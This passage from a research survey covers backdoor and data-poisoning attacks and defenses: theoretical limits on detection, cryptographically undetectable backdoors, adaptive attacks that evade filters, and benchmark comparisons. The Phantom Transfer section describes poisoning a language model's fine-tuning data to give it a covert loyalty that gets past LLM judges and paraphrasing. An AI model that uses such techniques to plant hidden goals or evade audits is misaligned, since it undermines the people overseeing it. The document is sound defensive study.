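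Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor defense, including certified ones, must make assumptions. A certified defense can be both accurate and robust only if the features that matter for accuracy appear in more training examples than the attacker can change, and many useful features are too rare for that. Certificates based on votes are still valid in that case, but the rare features limit how many correct predictions the defense can certify.

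### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues look for one that is hard to violate without weakening the attack. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a red square". The support of a feature is the set of training examples that have it. Its strength is the effect that one more such example has on the model. More precisely, let g(k) be the average output on examples with the feature, for models whose training data contains exactly k other examples with it. "Output" here means how strongly the model favors the example's label. The strength at k is then

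s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

An extra photograph of a rare dog breed noticeably improves the model's output on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature, while an extra photograph with grass in it changes little.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger, by some margin, than every other feature with equally large support. They argue that a successful attack makes this likely. The model does not respond to the trigger without poison and responds strongly with all of it, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defense would have no reason to flag the planted one first. But a defender may care which feature was planted, because if a natural feature like the tennis ball is the strongest in the data, the method will discard photographs of tennis balls and may leave the poison in place.

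Khaddaj and colleagues use this assumption to prove a theorem. For each training example, the defender estimates how much every other training example contributes to the model's output on it. These contributions are large between poisoned examples. By the theorem, if the trigger's margin over other features is large enough relative to the error of the estimates, the poisoned examples are exactly the group that maximizes a suitably adjusted sum of mutual contributions.

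Using the theorem takes a lot of compute. In each experiment, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 to estimate the contributions. Finding the best group exactly is also too slow, and the defender doesn't know its size, so the researchers ran an approximate search for several sizes. The theorem doesn't cover this search, but in all eight experiments, after they removed the most suspicious 10% or 20% of the data and retrained, accuracy on triggered images was within one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

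One of these experiments used clean-label poison without adversarial perturbations, which should violate the assumption behind incompatibility clustering. With 10% of the data poisoned, accuracy on triggered images was 71% after incompatibility clustering and 85% after the new method.

The strongest-feature assumption failed in one experiment, a dirty-label attack on 5% of the data. Random halves of the training set already contained enough poison to make the backdoor fully effective, so one more poisoned example made no difference and the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. The strength estimates separated poisoned from clean examples with a score of 61% (50% is guessing and 100% is perfect), compared with at least 97% in the other seven experiments. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the score to 99%. But the researchers discovered the problem by comparing their estimates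 with the true list of poisoned examples, which a real defender doesn't have.

### Detection without knowledge of the attacker

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) states the limit as a theorem. Let P₀ be the distribution of clean examples and P_b the distribution of poisoned ones. With equal probability, either all N training examples come from P₀, or each comes from P_b with probability γ and from P₀ otherwise. The detector must determine which case occurred, and a random guess is wrong half the time.

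The theorem assumes a detector with access to the whole training set and the exact distribution P₀, which is more than real defenders have. A defender with only the trained model and a few clean examples can't do better than this detector. But the detector has no access to P_b, and it must work for every allowed pair of distributions. Nobody could detect poison that has the same distribution as clean data, so Pichler and colleagues require the two distributions to differ by a total variation distance of at least 1 − β. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example. With β = 0.001, the clean and poisoned distributions barely overlap.

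Let |X| be the number of different examples that could possibly occur, and α the largest error probability of the detector over all allowed pairs. If |X| is infinite and β is above zero, α cannot be less than 1/2. In other words, for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it is no better than a coin toss. If |X| is finite, the detector needs at least

N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √( ¼ (ln 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/(2α)) )

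training examples, which for large |X| grows like the square root of β|X|.

An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are a million possible examples, all equally likely in clean data. An attacker picks 10,000 of them and draws the whole training set from those, so the distance between the distributions is 0.99. To a detector that doesn't know the list, 50 different examples from it look like any other 50. Only repeats would reveal the attack, and 50 draws from the list contain a repeat less than 12% of the time. By the formula, a detector needs at least 127 examples to keep its error at or below 10% for all such pairs of distributions.

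Real datasets have far more possible examples. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the bound for CIFAR-10 is more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images, while the training set has 50,000. Even for a small medical table on heart disease, the bound is over 100,000 records. The bound is small only when the data has very few possible values. For the Iris dataset of flower measurements, it is a few dozen examples.

A companion theorem shows that detection is possible when |X| is small enough. A detector with error α exists whenever

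α > 2|X| exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|²).

The defense can count how often each possible example occurs and compare the counts with P₀. For black-and-white images of two by two pixels with two possible labels, there are 32 possible examples (|X| = 32). If the attacker poisons 10% of the data, about 330,000 examples are enough for an error of 10%. Neither theorem settles whether detection is possible in the wide gap between them.

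The impossibility result applies to defenses that must handle every clean distribution, including ones that look nothing like photographs, and every sufficiently different poison, whether or not it produces a working backdoor. A defender who can justify excluding some pairs of clean distribution and poison faces an easier problem. Pichler and colleagues connect this problem to out-of-distribution detection, the task of deciding whether data comes from a different source than a reference sample. If that task is learnable for the remaining pairs, a defender with the training set and enough clean examples can come arbitrarily close to the accuracy of one who knows both P₀ and P_b.

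The theorem of Pichler and colleagues does not rule out certificates such as those of Jia and colleagues, which protect individual predictions without deciding whether the data is poisoned. Pichler and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that their theorem shows why nobody can build certifiable defenses against a capable attacker in general.

### Room for a second rule

Whether poison produces a working backdoor depends on the model as well as the data. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines the memorization capacity of a learning problem as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a model can label arbitrarily while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly.

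Suppose a classifier outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The input x₁ is between −1 and 1, and its sign is the correct label. The input x₂ is the brightness of a corner pixel that is always 0 in clean images. The weight w₂ has no effect on clean data, so an attacker can use it for a backdoor. If the attacker adds examples with negative x₁, a bright corner (x₂ = 1) and the label "positive", the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 fit all the clean and poisoned data. If clean images had every possible brightness in that corner, the nonzero w₂ that the backdoor needs would misclassify some of them.

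Manoj and Blum prove that, in their threat model, a backdoor attack exists exactly when the memorization capacity for the permitted triggers is at least one. For linear classifiers with d inputs whose clean data varies in only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s, so each unused dimension raises the minimum capacity available to the attacker. The threat model covers mislabeled examples with triggers that don't change the true class, and it requires that some model fit the poisoned training set without error. A capacity of zero therefore doesn't rule out attacks that leave some training error.

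Manoj and Blum also show that a defender who knows the possible triggers can detect poisoning. The defender trains a model to give the right label even when any of these triggers is in the image. In the white-square attack, the model must then label a cat with a square "cat" to fit the clean photographs and "dog" to fit the poisoned ones. No model can do both, so the training error stays high and reveals the poison. With enough data, the defender either notices the high error or obtains a model without the backdoor. In a test on handwritten digits, the training error did rise with the share of poison, but Manoj and Blum note that their theory does not automatically extend to deep networks.

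### When the attacker trains the model

An attacker who trains the model has more freedom than one who only supplies data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company for a model that approves or rejects loans. With a secret key, the company can work out how to alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it.

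Their definition of "undetectable" compares an honest training procedure, which produces an ordinary model, with a malicious one, which produces a backdoored model and a key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting models apart noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, so a defender with unlimited computing time might still detect the backdoor. Black-box undetectability holds against a defender who sees only the model's inputs and outputs, and white-box undetectability holds against one who also sees its weights.

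The black-box result applies to every kind of model. It assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Much of cryptography requires the same assumption. The backdoored model misbehaves only on inputs that contain a valid digital signature, and nobody can forge one without the key. A tester therefore can't find an input on which it differs from the original model. The construction does not hide the signature check from someone who examines the weights.

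The white-box result covers two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. The hidden weights are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting the tampering in the first kind of network would require solving lattice problems, whose difficulty is the basis for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Detecting it in the second would refute a standard conjecture about how hard it is to find hidden clusters in random graphs. If these problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, every efficient detector, existing or future, fails. The proofs don't cover most modern networks, in which training adjusts every layer.

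An undetectable backdoor is not always useful to its owner. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that for the lattice-based construction, people without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the backdoor. Their own construction covers deep networks and gives the keyholder a provable advantage. Even a defender with unlimited computing time can barely detect it, because honest and backdoored models have almost the same distribution. However, the keyholder can only find pairs of different inputs with unusually similar outputs, and cannot force a chosen label. The construction also requires a random, fixed first layer and later layers that neither greatly enlarge nor shrink differences between their inputs.

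*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) applies the definition to networks that contain obfuscated programs, whose workings stay hidden even from someone who has the full code. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest models must contain such programs too, and that the method is far from practical. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extend white-box undetectability to pretrained image classifiers with many layers. They compare the backdoored model with a slightly randomized version of the clean one.

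### Why these proofs don't cover ordinary poisoning

In all of these constructions, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that backdoors from poisoned data would probably be detectable, citing spectral filtering. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on attackers who work only through labels. Such an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers and labels the poisoned data accordingly. If the backdoor works on new triggers, training has learned the rule from those labels. A defender with equally many examples, each marked as a trigger or not, can run the same training and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore cannot use labels alone to plant a rule that is too hard to learn.

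Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one position, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The proof assumes the defender already has marked examples, but getting them is the difficult part. The proof also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimized using the secret.

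A defender may be able to recognize a trigger when it arrives, even if the attacker can choose the whole model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the attacker changes a function on a randomly chosen trigger and on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs. The defender then receives a function and an input and must decide whether the input is the trigger. If the trigger were not random, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender would have no way to tell which was the original.

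The defender trains fresh models on small samples of the function's own outputs and has them vote on the suspicious input. If ε is small, most samples contain no altered outputs, so the fresh models follow the original behavior and disagree with the backdoored function on the trigger. This works with near certainty when ε is much smaller than 1/V, where V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way. The defense is also efficient if an efficient algorithm can learn functions of that type. For the much larger class of all polynomial-size circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that obfuscation rules out an efficient defense, given standard cryptographic assumptions.

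### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as washing your hands removes germs you can't see. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses this analogy for a method that goes back to work on faulty programs in the 1980s. Suppose a program for addition modulo 100 gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, and a user needs 3 + 4. The user picks a random number, say 50, and asks the program for 3 + 50, which is 53, and 4 − 50, which is 54 modulo 100. The user then asks for 53 + 54 and gets 7. The user never asks for 3 + 4 directly, so a wrong answer planted there has no effect. The program answers all three random questions correctly more than half the time, so a majority vote over many repetitions is almost always right.

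Similar methods provably remove backdoors from a model when the correct labels nearly follow a linear function of the inputs. To predict the value for a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with it, runs the model on both and extrapolates. The defender repeats this with other random points and takes the median. Each random point has the same distribution as ordinary inputs, on which the model is usually accurate. But extrapolation magnifies errors. In the basic version, the model's error on most ordinary inputs must be 20n times smaller than the error the defender can accept, where n is the number of input values. For images the size of MNIST digits, with 784 pixels, that is a factor of 15,680. Other versions cover polynomials and some simple functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.

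These methods make no security assumption about the attack. The model must be accurate on average, but the defender can check that with a few random examples. The methods do assume that the correct labels have a known mathematical structure and that the attacker can't change the distribution of the data. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that secure removal, as they define it, can't work for every data distribution. Choudhary and colleagues also call for defenses that neutralize backdoors without identifying them, but the existing proofs apply only to linear functions, polynomials and shallow trees. Nobody has shown that photographs or ordinary text have a structure that would support the same guarantee.

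## What happens when the attacker knows the defense?

An empirical defense looks for a particular sign of poisoning, and an attacker who reads the paper proposing it learns which sign to avoid. If a filter discards examples that lie far from the rest of their class, the attacker can look for harmful examples that lie close to the rest. An attack designed with knowledge of the defense is called an adaptive attack. Keeping the filter secret offers limited protection, because defenders draw on a few published ideas and an attacker can try to evade all of them at once.

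### The filter as a constraint

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, wrote the adaptive attacker's task as an optimization problem. A filter gives each training example a score s(x, y), which is higher for stranger examples, and discards those with a score of τ or more. The attacker therefore wants to

maximize e(D′) over all D′ in B(D, r) whose poisoned examples satisfy s(x, y) < τ,

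where e(D′) is the test error, as before. The filter still helps, since it rules out some datasets, but any damage that is possible with the remaining ones is still available to the attacker.

The researchers tested five filters on two-class linear classifiers. Each filter used one criterion to discard examples: distance from the center of their class, distance from that center along the line between the two class centers, poor fit to a model trained on all the data, distance from the main directions in which the data varies, or distance from their fifth-nearest neighbor. The attacker could add 3% poisoned examples, and the defender removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. An attack counted as successful only if it raised the error substantially against every filter.

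A few examples can change what some of these filters remove. A lone poisoned example has no close neighbors, but six nearly identical ones each have five, so the nearest-neighbor filter keeps them all. Grouping the poison this way barely weakens the attack. For two common kinds of linear classifier, Koh and colleagues prove that copies of just two examples, one per class, can produce any model that a set of poisoned examples within a fixed convex region can produce. The filters based on class centers are harder to fool, because poisoning 3% of the data barely moves a center. But because the centers are stable, the attacker can easily predict which examples will pass and search among them for the most harmful ones.

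Existing attacks, which were not designed to evade filters, all failed against these defenses. The new attacks raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24%. On film reviews they raised it from 12% to 29%. A year earlier, Steinhardt and colleagues had reached 23% with the same share of poison. The new attacks did less damage to image classifiers. One attack raised the error from 1% to 8% on images of dogs and fish and hardly changed it on the digits 1 and 7.

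The measured strength of a defense also depended on how well the attacker solved the optimization problem. An older method, adjusted to get past the defense's filters, never pushed the spam filter's error above 10%. Better optimization more than doubled that figure with the same data, defensive filters and budget. A defender who tested only with the older method would have reported the system as much safer than it was.

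These attackers knew the clean data, the training procedure and the test set, which real attackers may not know. Their poisoned emails and reviews were also lists of word counts, which need not correspond to readable text, so a person might have noticed something that the filters missed.

### Narrow tests of backdoor defenses

An attacker can sometimes defeat a defense without an elaborate search. Veldanda and Garg built backdoors that defeated fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and STRIP in the cases described earlier. They attribute such failures to three gaps in how researchers had tested their own defenses.

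Researchers tried too few training settings for the attack. For example, the sunglasses backdoor survived fine-pruning after a change of settings that someone could make without intending to evade the defense. Researchers also made restrictive assumptions about triggers and their effects. One defense needed to know the trigger's size and position, so it did not apply to five of the nine backdoored models in the comparison.

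Researchers also did not try to violate their own defenses' assumptions. The defense Artificial Brain Stimulation looks for a single neuron that can switch the model to the attacker's label. Veldanda and Garg point out that an attacker can train a model in which several neurons must be active together to switch the label. Their backdoor that requires both a yellow triangle and a red square evaded the defense. They could test only this backdoor, because the available software worked for just one dataset and one network design.

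In their side-by-side comparison, Veldanda and Garg counted a defense as successful if fewer than 20% of triggered inputs still had their intended effect. By this generous standard, fine-pruning succeeded on one of the nine models and STRIP on two. Neural Cleanse succeeded on three, but for two of these the researchers had to give it the target label. Most of the backdoors were outside the range that the defenses' inventors had considered, so they were not even adaptive attacks in the strict sense. Veldanda and Garg recommend that researchers tune the attack against the defense as well as the defense against the attack, and that they make a reasonable attempt to break any strong assumption before publication.

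### Mixing poisoned and clean representations

Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering both assume latent separability, which seemed more secure than most such assumptions because it held for many different attacks. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) first confirmed that six existing attacks on CIFAR-10 all produced visibly separate groups of poisoned and clean images. They then asked whether an attacker who controls only some of the training data could prevent the separation.

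The researchers had two explanations for why the representations of poisoned and clean images separate. A model may learn such a strong signal for the trigger that it outweighs everything else in the image. Or it may learn the trigger as a separate rule, unrelated to the features it uses for ordinary images. Both explanations depend on the trigger perfectly predicting the label, as the white square does. The researchers therefore left the correct labels on some of the images with the trigger. To fit these images, the model has to combine the trigger with the rest of the picture, which brings the two sets of representations closer together. This also weakens the backdoor, so they used fainter and more varied triggers in training than at test time, when the full trigger can still outweigh the ordinary features.

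They tried two versions, one with a picture blended into the whole image and one with small patches. They tested Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering, and two newer methods that also rely on separability, SCAn and SPECTRE. The table gives the share of poisoned images that each method removed, averaged over three runs, each with 150 mislabeled images.

| Defense | Six existing attacks | Adaptive attack, blended picture | Adaptive attack, patches |
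|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 54–98% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation Clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% | 0% |

The change is clearest for SPECTRE. In models retrained on data that SPECTRE had cleaned, the six existing attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time, while the adaptive attacks succeeded 69% and 95% of the time. Anyone who tested only the existing attacks would have concluded that SPECTRE removes nearly all poison.

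Evading detection made the attack less effective. As Qi and colleagues added more correctly labeled images with the blended trigger, the share of poison that SPECTRE removed fell from 67% to zero, but the success rate of the undefended attack also fell, from 89% to 57%. The attacks became much easier to detect when the number of mislabeled images rose to 1,000, because the model then learned a strong signal for the trigger despite the correct labels. With the true list of poisoned images, which a defender would not have, the researchers could still find a boundary that partly separated them from the clean images. The results show that backdoors do not always produce separable groups, but they leave open whether an attacker who controls only data can remove the difference completely.

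### Phantom Transfer

In all of these image attacks, each poisoned example contains a trigger or a wrong label that somebody could in principle identify. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studies poison without any such mark. In its scenario, an AI laboratory fine-tunes a language model on questions and answers that an attacker has altered so that the model will favor a particular person, country or religion. The worry is that a model could have a secret loyalty, meaning that it covertly promotes somebody's interests.

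The attack builds on subliminal learning, a 2025 finding that a language model can pick up a trait, such as a fondness for owls, from another model's output even when the text is unrelated to the trait. The original experiments used material such as strings of numbers, and the effect nearly vanished when the two models came from different families. Draganov and colleagues instead used Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. They told a "teacher" model to love a chosen target and to answer briefly, then removed every answer that mentioned the target or that another language model rated as even slightly favorable to it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching short answers. For example, one answer in the dataset with the United Kingdom as its target defines an API as "A software intermediary."

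The researchers then fine-tuned "student" models on these answers and asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favorite religion, leader or country. When the teacher had no hidden preference, students almost never named the target. When it had one, the attack worked in nearly all combinations of two teachers, four students and four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom), even when teacher and student came from different model families. For example, when Google's Gemma 3 wrote the answers for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the student named Reagan 80% of the time, even after the researchers removed a random tenth of the data. Success varied widely and unpredictably. Qwen3-14B, tested as a further student, named Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%.

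#### Eleven defenses

The researchers applied 11 defenses to the data before training. One removed a random tenth of the examples, as a control. Two compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset, and two used a language model as a judge to flag suspicious examples. Each pair consisted of a basic version, for a defender who knows nothing about the attack, and an "oracle" version. The oracle judge received a description of the attack's target and method, and the oracle word count used a clean copy of the same dataset as its reference. Another defense had a language model paraphrase every answer. The other five were Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE, a general outlier detector and a classifier trained on real examples of the poison.

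To check that the filters worked, the researchers ran them on earlier attacks. Both basic filters found every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset with a conspicuous trigger word. A judge given a full description of two covert encoding schemes removed every encoded example and no clean ones. On the new datasets, no word-frequency filter or judge flagged more than 6% of the examples, and the researchers report similar false-alarm rates on clean data.

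With Gemma 3 as the teacher and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as students, the attack's average success rate was 58% after random removal, 51% after filtering by the oracle judge and 36% after paraphrasing. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, but paraphrasing sometimes had a large effect. It reduced mentions of Reagan by GPT-4.1 mini from 78% to 24%, and mentions of Stalin by GPT-4.1 from 33% to 8%. It was also unreliable, since GPT-4.1 mini named the United Kingdom more often after paraphrasing than before. The classifier trained on real poison stopped the attack for Stalin but left success rates of 34% to 56% for the other three targets.

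An explanation of how the attacker made the poison may not be enough for a judge to recognize it in a single answer. The researchers don't know what to look for either, but they suspect that models learn common associations between a target and subtle patterns of wording, which would explain why the effect transfers between model families and often survives paraphrasing. The attacker had also made the oracle judge's task especially hard by using the same language model, with an explanation of the attack, to remove revealing answers. That filtering eliminated most of what the judge could recognize before the defender saw the data.

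#### Limits of the attack

In the default setting, the attacker had written every answer in the dataset. Most poisoning research gives the attacker control of far less of the data, so it is unsurprising that some defenses failed. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for a poisoned minority within a class, and here there was no clean majority to compare it with. The researchers also applied these methods to representations from a separate, general-purpose text model, although both were designed for representations from a model trained on the suspect data. A certificate would not help at this level of poisoning either, because an attacker who may replace the whole dataset can choose any dataset.

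The proportion of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. An attacker who supplies a small part of a large collection would therefore have much less influence than the main results suggest. The effect was also stronger for requests with many possible answers, such as stories, which give the teacher more room to express a preference.

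The researchers also tested a backdoored version, in which mentions of Reagan made the student favor Catholicism. Half of the training data was poisoned, and the backdoor survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing.

Audits of the finished models had mixed results. When the researchers asked a poisoned model with no trigger direct questions, such as what its favorite thing was, another language model flagged a problem in 100% of the evaluations, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned model. These questions resemble the ones used to measure the attack's success, so a model that always favors Reagan is likely to reveal it. Direct questions worked much less well on the backdoored version, which needs the trigger. Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores, with or without a trigger. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test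 whether human reviewers would notice the poisoned data, and they studied only datasets of short answers.

Despite these limits, the experiments show that a filter can miss nearly all the poison even when it is given a description of how the attack works and performs perfectly on older attacks. They don't show that a small number of these poisoned examples could both get past the same filters and change a model.

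### Defenses that withstood adaptive attacks

Defenders have responded with methods designed or tested against adaptive attackers. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a cat photograph with a trigger tends to resemble other cats in a network's early layers and the attacker's chosen class, say dogs, only in later ones. A real dog is close to other dogs in more of the layers. An earlier method, TED, measures this by ranking all examples by their distance from the input at each layer and recording the rank of the closest example of the predicted class. The ranks K₁, K₂, …, K_N for the N layers describe the input's path, and TED flags inputs with unusual paths.

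Adaptive attacks weakened TED because it compared each input's path with the paths of clean inputs from all classes, so a triggered input could pass by resembling any of them. TED-LaST compares the input's path only with those of clean inputs from the predicted class. It also multiplies each rank by a weight that is larger for layers that clearly separate that class from the others.

Mo and colleagues tested both versions on the two attacks by Qi and colleagues. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of triggered inputs that a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. On CIFAR-10, TED scored 69% and 79%, and TED-LaST scored 94% and 93%. The researchers also designed stronger attacks that combined correctly labeled triggered images, partial triggers and several target labels. TED-LaST scored at least 86% on all of them. TED-LaST needs clean, labeled examples,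 and the experiments used 200 per class.

The scores come from test sets in which half the inputs contained a trigger. In normal use, triggers would be rare. If one input in 1,000 has a trigger and the method detects 93% of such inputs while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones, about 98% of its alarms are false. Whether a defender can tolerate this depends on how much work it takes to check each alarm.

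The attacks also target earlier defenses more than TED-LaST itself. Each technique they use came from existing work, and none of the combinations directly optimizes a triggered input's path to look like a real dog's. The results show that TED-LaST withstands known ways of hiding poison, including new mixtures of them, but not how it would hold up against an attack on its own assumption.

Zhu and colleagues designed three attacks to violate the assumptions of their own decoy-branch defense, which uses a small side branch to absorb the backdoor early in training. The first was meant to slow the learning of poisoned images, the second to keep the side branch from learning them, and the third to make their representations resemble those of clean images. Without the defense, the backdoors succeeded 99.99%, 99.84% and 81% of the time. With it, the rates fell to 0%, 0.01% and 1.9%.

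The threat model gave the attacker no access to the victim's training, so the attacker had to prepare the triggers on a substitute model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the defense succeeded because the prepared properties did not carry over when training started again from different random parameters. In the attack on the side branch, the branch still learned the poisoned images first, as the defense assumes. The experiment is therefore evidence that the assumption is difficult to violate by this route, but it does not show that the defense works when the assumption is false.

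Other experiments in the same paper suggest that it doesn't. The standard side branch has two blocks of layers, and two attacks with complex triggers, neither adapted to the defense, succeeded about 1% of the time against it. With one block or three, they succeeded between 65% and 86% of the time. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't measure its success rate to choose the right size, and has to trust that the standard one works. Zhu and colleagues leave harder optimized attacks to future work.

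### What passing an adaptive test shows

In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defense to choose D′. This usually gives a tighter lower bound on the worst case than an attack that ignores the defense, but it is still only a lower bound. A failed attack can mean that the defense is strong or that the search was weak. Researchers generally can't solve the attacker's problem exactly, so they rely on approximations, and the spam-filter experiments show how much difference a better approximation can make.

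The most informative tests measure whether the attack removed the sign that the defense relies on. Qi and colleagues did this by measuring how far apart the poisoned and clean groups were. If the sign is gone and the defense still works, its success has some other cause, which is worth finding. If the sign is still there, as it was in the side-branch attack, the test is better evidence about the attacker's method than about the defense. It also helps to vary the budget and to have people other than the defense's inventors design the attacks, since the inventors have less reason to keep trying after the first few fail.

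Passing such a test does have practical value. If evading a defense forces the attacker to accept a weaker backdoor, as it did with SPECTRE, or to obtain a copy of the victim's training setup, some attackers will give up or fail. The defender can't assume that all of them will, because the next attacker designs the poison after the defense is public, and the defender may not learn of a successful evasion until the model is in use.

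The failed attacks on the digits 1 and 7 are different because the approximate upper bound of Steinhardt and colleagues had already ruled out large damage from so little poison when both filters based on class centers are in place. No such bound ruled out large damage to the spam filter, so the older attack's failure to exceed 10% meant only that nobody had yet found a better attack.

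## Do defenses carry over to other data types, architectures and datasets?

A defense can fail even when the attacker doesn't try to evade it, because the defender's data or model differs from those it was tested on. Its developers chose thresholds, layers and training settings using a few benchmarks, and the sign of poisoning it relies on may be weaker or absent elsewhere. Defenders therefore need to know how widely a defense works, even if they expect only unsophisticated attackers.

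### What researchers test on

Abad and colleagues surveyed how 183 papers evaluated their defenses. More than 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most papers tested their defenses on one to three kinds of model, typically from the ResNet family of image classifiers, and against one to five attacks. The five most popular attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker.

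Researchers have tested most of the defenses on only one type of data, usually images. Of the 160 that Abad and colleagues counted by data type, 140 had been tested on a single type and 20 on several. Of those 20, 70% examine the model's parameters, compared with 44% of the rest. Every neural network has parameters, whereas a method such as blending photographs has no direct equivalent for text.

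### Larger datasets with more classes

To find out how much the setting matters, Abad and colleagues tested 16 published defenses against five attacks, at several poisoning rates, on four network designs. They count 15 defenses in the main text because they list I-BAU and BAN as one entry. The datasets were MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They ran each defense with the default settings from its published code. The roughly 2,800 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing.

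The table shows results for six of the defenses with 1% of the data poisoned, averaged over attacks and network designs. For comparison, undefended models trained on clean data averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K.

| Defense | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, attack success | ImageNet-1K, clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% | 0.2% |
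| Neural Attention Distillation | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.2% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| Spectral Signatures | 57.9% | 63.5% | 16.0% | 84.6% |
| BadExpert | 82.1% | 73.9% | 76.8% | 57.3% |
| PDB | 64.8% | 36.7% | did not finish | did not finish |

For all four network designs tested on ImageNet-1K, only Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, both stopped the attacks and kept the model accurate. This success did not carry over to CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset, where Metasift with the same settings produced models that were correct about one time in eight.

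Neural Attention Distillation, by contrast, was among the better defenses on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-1K it left models with an accuracy of 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The attack success rate of 50% there is little evidence about whether the backdoor survived, because a model that gives every image the same label scores either 0% or 100%.

Incompatibility clustering did well in its inventors' tests, but the simple patch attack from BadNets still succeeded against it 93.8% of the time on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, the defense did not finish within the ten-hour limit.

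The number of classes may explain part of this pattern. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering need the poison to be a minority within its class. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only 500 per class, compared with 5,000. An attacker who poisons 1% of the dataset and gives all of those images one label fills half of that class with poison. At 5%, the poison outnumbers the genuine images by about five to one. On ImageNet-1K, even 1% means more than 10,000 poisoned images in a class with about 1,300 genuine ones. On CIFAR-100, attack success after filtering with Spectral Signatures rose from 41% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 95% at 20%, although more poison also makes the attack itself stronger.

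These results probably understate what the defenses can do, since Abad and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would have helped several of them. A defender with clean test images would notice an accuracy of 0.1% and could try other settings. But if the model is still accurate and the backdoor still works, as often happened with BadExpert, the defender sees nothing wrong and can't measure the attack success rate, so they can't tune the defense to lower it.

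The ImageNet-1K results also depend on only three attacks, because the other two succeeded less than 2% of the time even without a defense. Results from a single run can also be misleading. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defenses, while clean accuracy was mostly stable.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

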